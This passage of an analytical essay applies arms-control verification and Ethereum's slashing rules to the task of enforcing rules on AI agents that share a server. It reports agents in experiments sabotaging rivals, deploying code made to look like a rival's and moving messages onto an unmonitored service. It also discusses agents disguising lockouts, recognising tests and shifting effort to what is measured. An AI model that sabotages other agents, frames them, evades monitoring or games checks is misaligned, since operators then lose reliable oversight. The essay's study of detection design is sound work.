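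One very visible sign had been an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while US agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States, where some scientists found it plausible. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, conceded in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

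A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson published strong independent evidence in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores.

So the cause stayed in dispute for 13 to 15 years, even though dozens of people had died and the suspected building was known. The leak alone didn't quite prove a breach, because the convention allows small amounts for protective research and Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak. Outsiders needed insiders' testimony to learn what the laboratory had been making.

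The "yellow rain" accusation was itself doubtful. In 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill, and a US laboratory had found toxins in a few samples. Other laboratories mostly failed to find them. Meselson, the bee expert Thomas Seeley and others showed that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen, and argued that they were wild honeybee droppings. United Nations investigators reached no firm conclusion, and the US government has never withdrawn the charge.

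The bee explanation accounts fairly convincingly for the spots, but not for everything the refugees described. Nobody had an independent record of what the aircraft had released, and many samples reached laboratories long after the alleged attacks. A platform that banned sabotage without keeping logs would have similar trouble, because agents could hide real sabotage and blame rivals for ordinary crashes.

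### Nuclear material and disarmament talks

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a ban that inspectors check in great detail and a duty that they don't check. The ban forbids countries without nuclear weapons from diverting nuclear material to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance through safeguards, a system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections.

The IAEA made the ban measurable by deciding how much missing material matters and how soon inspectors should notice. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. "Timely detection" means finding a diversion before the country could turn the material into a weapon. The traditional goal is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium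 in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

For declared material, inspectors begin with accounting:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A shortfall in a nuclear plant's accounts doesn't always mean that material is missing, because measurements have errors. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and errors in the annual balance have a standard deviation of 1% of that, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can't raise the alarm until about 132 kilograms seem to be missing. If someone steals 8 kilograms, the probability of an alarm rises only from 5% to about 6%. Inspectors at large plants therefore can't rely on annual accounts alone, so they also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

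Accounting also can't find material that a country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The IAEA responded by developing the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and wider access. For a country without this agreement, the agency still concludes only that declared material has remained in peaceful use.

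Article VI of the same treaty requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. No agency measures their progress, and there is no equivalent of a significant quantity. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the judges of the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, agreed unanimously that states must not only pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith but also bring them "to a conclusion".

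This reading made the duty more demanding and would make success easy to recognise, because states would have an agreement to show. It did much less to help prove failure, because the court set no deadline and a nuclear-armed state can always reply that negotiations haven't finished.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without examining how the states had negotiated. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the three states could not have been aware that the country opposed their conduct. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote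 decided it.

A full hearing would have been difficult too. Nuclear-armed states can cite the fall in the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, while their critics can cite the new weapons these states are building. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, a treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. NIPP (2026), a US think tank, calls the suspension illegal and notes that the United States kept to the limits until the end. Russia blamed US hostility. A court deciding which country had failed to negotiate in good faith would have to judge their motives, and it would not have the list of forbidden acts that labour law provides.

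### Duties that make bans checkable

The INF Treaty also forbade each side to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, such as reconnaissance satellites. Treaties between the two countries had included this ban since 1972. The ban protects the evidence for every other rule. Crude breaches are fairly easy to detect, because a country will soon notice if someone has blinded its satellite.

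Concealment is harder to judge. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never took effect, let each side encrypt the radio signals from its missile tests unless the encryption impeded verification. The two sides then argued for years about how much encryption the treaty allowed.

The INF Treaty avoided some of this argument by adding definite duties. Up to six times a year, the Soviet Union had to open the roofs of its SS-25 garages at short notice so that US satellites could check that bases for these permitted missiles weren't hiding SS-20s. A refusal would have been a breach whether or not there was an SS-20 inside. Similarly, when inspectors named a site, the country had to get them there within nine hours in most cases. Starting one hour after they named it, the country could not remove any missiles that the treaty covered.

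The ban on possessing missiles was hard to confirm, so the treaty relied on duties to declare, report and give access, which were much easier to check. An operator could do something similar by forbidding agents to alter the logs and requiring each agent to send a signed status report every minute. A missing report would be evidence of a breach even if nobody could prove sabotage, but the operator would first have to check that a rival hadn't silenced the agent.

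### How much of this applies to AI agents

An operator has several advantages over an arms inspector. Inspection requires the consent of the inspected state, which can withdraw it, as Russia did when it suspended New START. An operator can make logging a condition of using the server. It can also issue every account, so it doesn't have to trust agents to declare their accounts. Undeclared activity can then happen only where the operator isn't watching, such as on outside servers or the package service that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board.

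Operators can also repeat events, while nobody could rerun the Sverdlovsk outbreak with the laboratory closed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a version of this for treaties, in which inspectors could rerun a sample of a data centre's declared computations to check that its records are true. Working out what an agent would have done in other circumstances is harder.

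Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to account for computer chips, similar to the IAEA's accounting for plutonium. A data centre would explain how it used its chips and show that too few chip-hours remained unexplained for a forbidden training run. If it has 10,000 chips and accounts for 99% of their time over 30 days, 72,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, far too few to train a leading model.

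This works because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing. Locking a rival's account takes a single command, so disabling another agent has no useful equivalent of a significant quantity, and no realistic accounting of an agent's computing time could rule it out. An agent also doesn't have to test the command first, as a country has to test a missile.

Random checks have the same weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, a report on building security devices into AI chips, propose thorough tests on perhaps one device in every 1,000. If inspectors test a share p of all devices and n devices are compromised, the chance of testing at least one compromised device is

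1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of detection is 63% with 1,000 compromised devices but only 1% with ten. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. Likewise, an operator who read one transcript in every 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance of seeing a lockout that appeared in only one transcript. The operator therefore needs automatic checks on every command. Checking everything is feasible on a server but not across a country.

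Speed also makes timely detection harder. The IAEA's goals allow weeks or months because a country needs time to turn plutonium into a bomb. An agent can kill a process in a fraction of a second, so even an immediate alarm may come too late. Some damage is easier to repair on a server, where an operator can restore an account or a file from a backup, but a backup can't undo a missed migration deadline.

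Hidden agents also leave few physical signs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how well proposed AI treaties would work if dangerous activities required less and less computing. They conclude that monitoring known chips would remain feasible but finding hidden ones would become intractable. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. An agent that attacks a server from outside may need only a tiny fraction of one data centre's computing power.

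Agents are hard to count because software can be copied. Unlike a missile, an agent may be able to start more copies of itself, and Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the model inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

One treaty rule is more useful when agents are copies of the same model. Under the INF Treaty, testing one missile as a weapon classified every missile of that type as a weapon. If one copy of a model works out how to disable its rivals, an operator can reasonably assume that the other copies could too, and restrict them all. But this doesn't show that the others have disabled any rivals, since copies with different instructions may behave differently.

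A good record may also be a poor guide to future conduct. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a state's promise not to abuse its power is less credible when its leaders or their aims may change. Leaders usually change every few years, while a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing the agent's name or account. An operator who has watched an agent comply with a ban for a year may have to start observing it afresh after an update.

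Full records would help less with a duty like Article VI. An operator can read every offer two agents exchange, which no court could do for decades of nuclear diplomacy. But even with a complete record, the operator can't detect every sham negotiation.

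## Penalties, false accusations and the redesign of duties

An operator that can't detect every breach can try to deter breaches by raising the penalty for those it detects. But a higher penalty also does more harm to agents that the operator accuses by mistake. Enforcement therefore depends on how often the operator misses a breach and how often it convicts an agent that kept the rule.

### When obeying a rule pays

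Suppose agent A can gain g in each period by breaking a rule. If A breaks it, the operator finds a breach with probability p. If A obeys, the operator wrongly finds a breach with probability q. Each finding costs A a penalty S. An obedient A loses qS on average, while a disobedient A gets g − pS. Obeying pays at least as well when

−qS ≥ g − pS

which simplifies to

(p − q)S ≥ g

False alarms weaken deterrence because an agent that risks the penalty even when it obeys has less reason to obey. If the probability of penalizing an agent that obeys (q) is as large as the probability of penalizing one that violates the rule (p), no penalty is large enough to deter violations.

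In an invented example, an agent gains 10 by breaking either of two rules. Under a ban on locking other agents' accounts, the operator catches 90% of breaches and wrongly accuses one obedient agent in 1,000. Under a duty to "cooperate reasonably", it catches 60% of breaches and wrongly accuses one obedient agent in ten. Deterring breaches of the ban takes a penalty of about 11.1, and an obedient agent loses 0.011 per period on average. Deterring breaches of the duty takes a penalty of 20, and an obedient agent loses an average of 2 per period, a fifth of what it could gain by cheating.

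The accusations also differ in reliability. If ten of 1,000 agents are in breach, the operator enforcing the ban accuses nine of them and about one innocent agent, so roughly 90% of its accusations are right. The operator enforcing the duty accuses six guilty agents and 99 innocent ones, so only about 6% are right.

The ban does well here because the operator catches nearly every lockout. If agents disguise their lockouts and the operator catches only 5%, the penalty has to rise to about 204, ten times the penalty for the vague duty. The ban still leads to fewer false accusations than that duty. But it compares badly with a duty to deliver any requested file through the operator's own service within ten minutes. Suppose the operator catches 95% of breaches of this duty and wrongly accuses 1% of obedient agents, perhaps because its service sometimes fails. The operator then wrongly accuses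 ten times as many obedient agents as it does under the ban. But the penalty is so much smaller that obedient agents lose only about half as much on average, and a larger share of the accusations are right.

| Rule | p | q | Penalty needed | Average cost to an obedient agent | Accusations that are right if 1% are in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, open lockouts | 0.9 | 0.001 | 11.1 | 0.011 | 90% |
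| Duty to cooperate reasonably | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 6% |
| Ban, disguised lockouts | 0.05 | 0.001 | 204 | 0.20 | 34% |
| Duty to deliver within ten minutes | 0.95 | 0.01 | 10.6 | 0.11 | 49% |

A penalty of 204 may also be impossible to collect. If A's owner has put down a deposit of 100 and can abandon the account, A can lose at most 100, and the penalty deters A only if p exceeds q by at least 0.1. No penalty the operator could collect would deter the disguised lockouts.

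The operator might respond with a more sensitive alarm that catches 30% of disguised lockouts and wrongly accuses 5% of obedient agents. The penalty then falls to 40, but an obedient agent loses 2 per period and only 6% of accusations are right, exactly as under the vague duty. The match is no coincidence. When the operator sets the lowest penalty that deters, an obedient agent's average cost is

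qS = g/(p/q − 1)

An obedient agent's expected penalty depends on the ratio of p to q, which is 6 in both cases. That ratio and the share of agents in breach determine the proportion of accusations that are correct. Cutting false alarms therefore does a lot to protect innocent agents. Under the vague duty, catching every breach would reduce an obedient agent's expected penalty from 2 to 1.1, while halving the false alarms would reduce it to 0.9.

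Successful deterrence makes accusations less reliable. If only one agent in 1,000 breaks the ban on open lockouts, the share of accusations that are correct falls from 90% to about 47%, even though the operator's checks are as accurate as before.

### Cooperation when signals are noisy

Agents that deal with one another repeatedly can also enforce cooperation by withdrawing it. Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a case of this in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The firms in their model agree to restrict output, but they can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm cheats, but also when demand is weak. The firms cooperate until the price drops below a trigger level, then fight a price war for a fixed number of periods before cooperating again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price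 war. The firms still have to fight these wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

The deterrence condition still applies, with lost cooperation as the penalty. Suppose A and B each gain 10 per round when they cooperate and nothing when they don't, and either can gain an extra 10 by cheating. As under the vague duty, a bad signal follows cheating with probability 0.6 and honest cooperation with probability 0.1. The penalty must therefore again be worth at least 20.

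If every bad signal stops cooperation for T rounds, the agents cooperate for ten rounds on average between stoppages. Each then gains an average of 100/(10 + T) per round, and if they care about later rounds almost as much as the present one, each loses about T times that average in a stoppage. The loss is 16.7 for a two-round stoppage, which is too little to deter cheating, and 23.1 for a three-round stoppage, which is enough. With three-round stoppages, the agents lose an average of three rounds in every 13, or 23% of their possible gains, even though neither ever cheats.

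Much of this waste comes from not knowing who cheated. In Green and Porter's model the price depends only on total output, so one firm's cheating looks the same as another's, and a price war punishes them all. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin studied more informative signals in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994). Roughly, their central condition requires a deviation by one player to change the probabilities of the signals differently from any deviation by another. Players who are patient enough can then get as close as they like to full cooperation, because they can punish one player in a way that benefits another.

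In the example, A and B could keep cooperating after a bad signal about A, with A giving B 20 of its later gains. A false alarm would then move value between the agents instead of destroying it, and if false alarms were equally common for both, neither would lose on average. But B would profit from framing A, so paying the accuser is safe only if the accuser can't fabricate the evidence. In Anthropic's migration experiment, agents did deploy code that appeared to belong to a rival.

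A signed command to lock an account identifies the agent that sent it, but a failed negotiation or a poor group result usually shows only that some agent may have held back. Enforcing a duty to cooperate therefore loses more cooperation to false alarms than enforcing a ban on disabling other agents, unless the operator divides the duty into acts owed by named agents.

### How Ethereum punishes double-signing and absence

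The Ethereum blockchain enforces a ban and a duty on automated parties. Its validators are programs that propose and vote on blocks of transactions, and each validator is backed by a deposit of at least 32 ether (ETH). CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush* reported over 900,000 active validators with a total stake of about 38.6 million ETH in 2026.

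Ethereum bans validators from signing contradictory messages. Its guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three offences: proposing two different blocks for the same slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, effectively changing history. Two signed messages are enough to prove any of them. The network then "slashes" the offender, destroying part of its deposit and removing it as a validator. The validator that publishes the proof earns a reward, which Ethereum's *Electra* specification sets at 1/4,096 of the offender's stake. A validator can't earn this reward by inventing an accusation, because the proof needs the offender's own signatures.

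A validator must vote about once every 6.4 minutes. If it misses a vote, it loses as much for the vote's two main parts as it would have earned by voting on time. If it fails to propose a block when its turn comes, it only forgoes the reward. The network doesn't distinguish between a validator that refused to vote and one that lost its connection. It applies a small penalty for each missed vote and stops when the validator returns.

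These are the current penalties for a validator with 32 ETH. The figures for absence use the total stake reported in 2026.

| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One day offline | About 0.0015 ETH |
| Contradictory messages, initial penalty | 0.0078 ETH |
| Contradictory messages, absence charges during the 36-day removal | About 0.05 ETH |
| Contradictory messages while 1% of all stake is slashed | A further 0.96 ETH |
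| Contradictory messages while a third of all stake is slashed | The whole deposit |

The last two rows come from a "correlation penalty" that Ethereum applies on day 18 of the removal. *Slashing*, Benjamin Edgington's guide on eth2book.info, explains that the offender loses a percentage of its stake equal to three times the percentage of all stake slashed in the 18 days before and after its offence. Nobody could infer intent from a single pair of messages, but the number of simultaneous breaches is rough evidence of it, since one double signature is probably a mistake and thousands at once may be an attack.

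The initial penalty for a provable breach is only about as much as a validator loses in five days offline. Before the Electra upgrade, it was 1/32 of the validator's stake, or 1 ETH for a validator with 32. Electra raised the maximum stake per validator to 2,048 ETH, and at the old rate a validator with that much would have lost 64 ETH for a single mistake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, which considered the higher limit in 2023, examined ways to reduce that risk. The new rate reduces the loss for such a validator to 0.5 ETH.

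The network also mostly punishes mistakes. According to eth2book.info, all but one of the known slashings happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps hoping to stay online more reliably. If so, the duty to be present led operators to break the ban on double-signing by accident. Edgington considered the earlier initial penalty unduly harsh on small operators and argued for abolishing it.

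Rated, which tracks validators, had counted 573 slashings by June 2026, fewer than one for every 1,500 validators then active. Kraken (108), Bitcoin Suisse (99) and Ankr (50) accounted for 257 of them. In one incident in September 2025, the network slashed 40 validators, most of them connected to Ankr (CryptoSlate, *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*). If each had staked 32 ETH, the correlation penalty would have added only about 0.003 ETH per validator.

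The low count doesn't prove that the penalties would deter a determined attacker. eth2book.info's *The Incentive Layer* describes a validator that accepted a slashing penalty of 1 ETH to gain around $20 million from the transactions it handled. The proof of its breach was certain, but the penalty was tiny compared with the gain. An operator setting a penalty for AI agents could also set it too low, because it may not know how much an agent's user stands to gain from a breach.

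Widespread absence is more serious, because the network needs two-thirds of all stake to finalise blocks. If it finalises none for more than four epochs (about 26 minutes), it starts an "inactivity leak" that drains the absent validators' deposits until the active ones hold two-thirds of the stake. The network can then finalise blocks again without anyone proving why the others are missing. An operator could similarly reassign a silent agent's task after an hour and determine blame later or not at all.

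### Turning duties into checkable acts

An operator can redesign a duty to improve each term in the deterrence condition. A deadline makes it possible to prove that an act didn't happen, and delivery through the operator's own service identifies which agent missed the deadline. Together they raise p and lower q, which is why the duty to deliver a file within ten minutes did so much better than the duty to cooperate reasonably.

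A deposit makes the penalty collectable and can also shift the burden of proof. Suppose A deposits 20 units of computing credit and gets them back by showing a receipt for the promised file. The operator no longer has to prove that A failed to deliver the file, because A has to prove delivery. But if B issues the receipt, B can make A lose its deposit by refusing to sign, so the operator should issue the receipt itself.

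Escrow reduces what an agent can gain from a breach. If A owes B a file and B owes A five hours of computing time, the operator can hold both and release them together. An agent that fails to deliver by the deadline gets nothing from the other side, so the penalty can be small. The operator can return what it holds without deciding who was at fault. But escrow can't give B back the time it spent waiting, and it works only for things the operator can hold and inspect.

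Ethereum's developers are testing a redesigned duty. Today, validators often rely on outside builders to assemble the transactions for a block, and the two sides depend on trusted go-betweens. Under the new rules, the proposer publishes a builder's commitment to a set of transactions, the builder must then reveal them, and a committee of validators attests whether the builder did so on time (Frances, 2026, in *Ethereum News*). The committee provides witnesses other than the party that was waiting, which an accusation of silence usually lacks. The upgrade containing these rules, Glamsterdam, was due on the Hoodi test network on 15 December 2026, but The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported no date for the main network.

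Some duties concern the quality of an agent's work, such as A's duty to check B's jobs carefully. The operator can replace "carefully" with a measurable requirement. Suppose a careful agent finds 95% of planted faults and a careless one finds 60%. The operator plants 20 faults and requires A to find at least 16. A careless agent will fail about 95% of the time and a careful one about 0.3% of the time. If A gains 10 by being careless, a penalty of 10.6 is enough to deter it, and a careful agent loses less than 0.03 per test on average. This makes a duty that seems to depend on judgment almost as enforceable as the ban on open lockouts, provided that A can't recognise the planted faults.

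Duties to answer and disclose, such as sending signed status reports, help where the operator can't measure the conduct directly. Suppose each report must state which processes A has stopped and why. A false report is harder to spot than a missing one, but it commits A to a specific account, and any later record that contradicts that account will prove it false. The operator has in effect replaced part of a duty to be honest with a ban on signing false statements.

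### Effort moves to what the operator measures

All these redesigns share a problem that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When an agent divides its effort between several tasks, a reward for one draws effort away from the rest. In their best-known example, teachers paid according to test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

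Suppose A has ten hours of computing time for helping B. It can share test results, which the operator counts, or give advice on B's design, which nobody can score. If A has no preference, it might spend five hours on each. Even a small reward for every shared result would then make it better for A to spend all ten hours sharing. B would get twice as many test results and no advice. Holmström and Milgrom show that when an unmeasured task matters enough, it can be best not to reward the measured one at all.

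Similar distortions have appeared in practice. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the swarms that merged most of their changes did so by rarely working on the same files. Ethereum measures whether validators are online, and some operators seem to have tried to stay online by duplicating their keys. The planted faults would also distort A's behavior if they were all of one type, because A would learn to look for that type and ignore others.

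Holmström and Milgrom also found that an employer can encourage a task it can't measure by limiting the agent's other opportunities. The operator could bar A from taking outside jobs during the hours set aside for B. That ban is easy to check and removes one reason for A to neglect its advice without rewarding anything else, but it can't ensure that the advice is good.

The same objection applies to bans. Suppose A can gain 10 by locking B out or 8 by flooding the job queue with requests. Without rules, A chooses the lockout. A ban on lockouts with a penalty of 11.1 makes flooding the better choice. The operator will then record no breaches, but B may be hardly better off. Other agents use the queue too, so the total harm could increase. The operator can add a cap on requests, but A may have a third method that gains it 6. The operator therefore can't conclude much from a fall in breaches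 without also measuring how the other agents are doing.

### Broad legal duties for AI agents

A broader rule would leave fewer gaps. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, covering about as wide a range as people's duties do. They argue that language models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so programmers no longer need to translate a few legal rules into code, as earlier scholars mostly assumed. They would make agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights, and would require developers and users to ensure that the agents obey.

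They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves the people they work for. A henchman resembles the "bad man" in Oliver Wendell Holmes's *The Path of the Law*, who cares about the law only because of what the courts may do to him. Such an agent fits the deterrence condition exactly, since it obeys only when (p − q)S is at least g. An agent that obeyed because the rule applied to it would obey even when it was unlikely to be caught, which matters most for covert breaches.

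Many legal duties depend on what someone knew or intended. *Law-Following AI* suggests inferring this from an agent's instructions, its written reasoning and the information it received. Another option is to ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm, regardless of what the agent itself thought. Suppose A deletes a shared cache, a store of files that several agents reuse, and B's jobs fail. No listed ban covers the deletion, but A would be at fault if it had seen that B was using the cache. To avoid hindsight bias, the operator could show several reviewers the information A had, but not the outcome, and ask what they would have expected.

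Reviewers will sometimes disagree, so a standard like this is likely to produce more false alarms than a list of forbidden commands. O'Keefe and colleagues don't think sanctions after the fact are enough, and their reasons closely fit the deterrence condition. Lawless conduct may be hard to detect and its effects hard to prove, which lowers p. Companies may arrange their affairs so that they can't pay, and governments often have immunity, both of which limit S. A human official may also fear punishment personally, while a henchman would obey mainly to keep its principal out of trouble.

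They therefore favour testing agents before deployment in some high-stakes settings, and permitting only those that prove they follow the law well enough. They are most confident about this for government work and unsure what to require of private companies. A rule less strict than licensing could require developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. Government agents could also refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a verified record of following the law. An operator could adopt all of these measures for a shared server. But the test is one more measured task, and agents may recognise it.

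*Law-Following AI* also considers cancelling the effects of unlawful conduct, for instance by letting a person withdraw from a contract that an agent obtained by deception. Cancellation suits broad standards because an agent wrongly found in breach loses only that deal. It is a weak deterrent on its own because it takes away only the gain. S therefore equals g, and (p − q)S can reach g only if the operator catches every breach and never accuses an innocent agent.

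Law-following agents would still have strong incentives to look for legal ways around the rules, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how lawmakers could find and close these gaps quickly. The operator of a shared server can close a gap faster than a legislature can. After it rules that A should have given notice before deleting the cache, it can add that requirement to its list the same day, and a checker can then verify compliance from the log alone.
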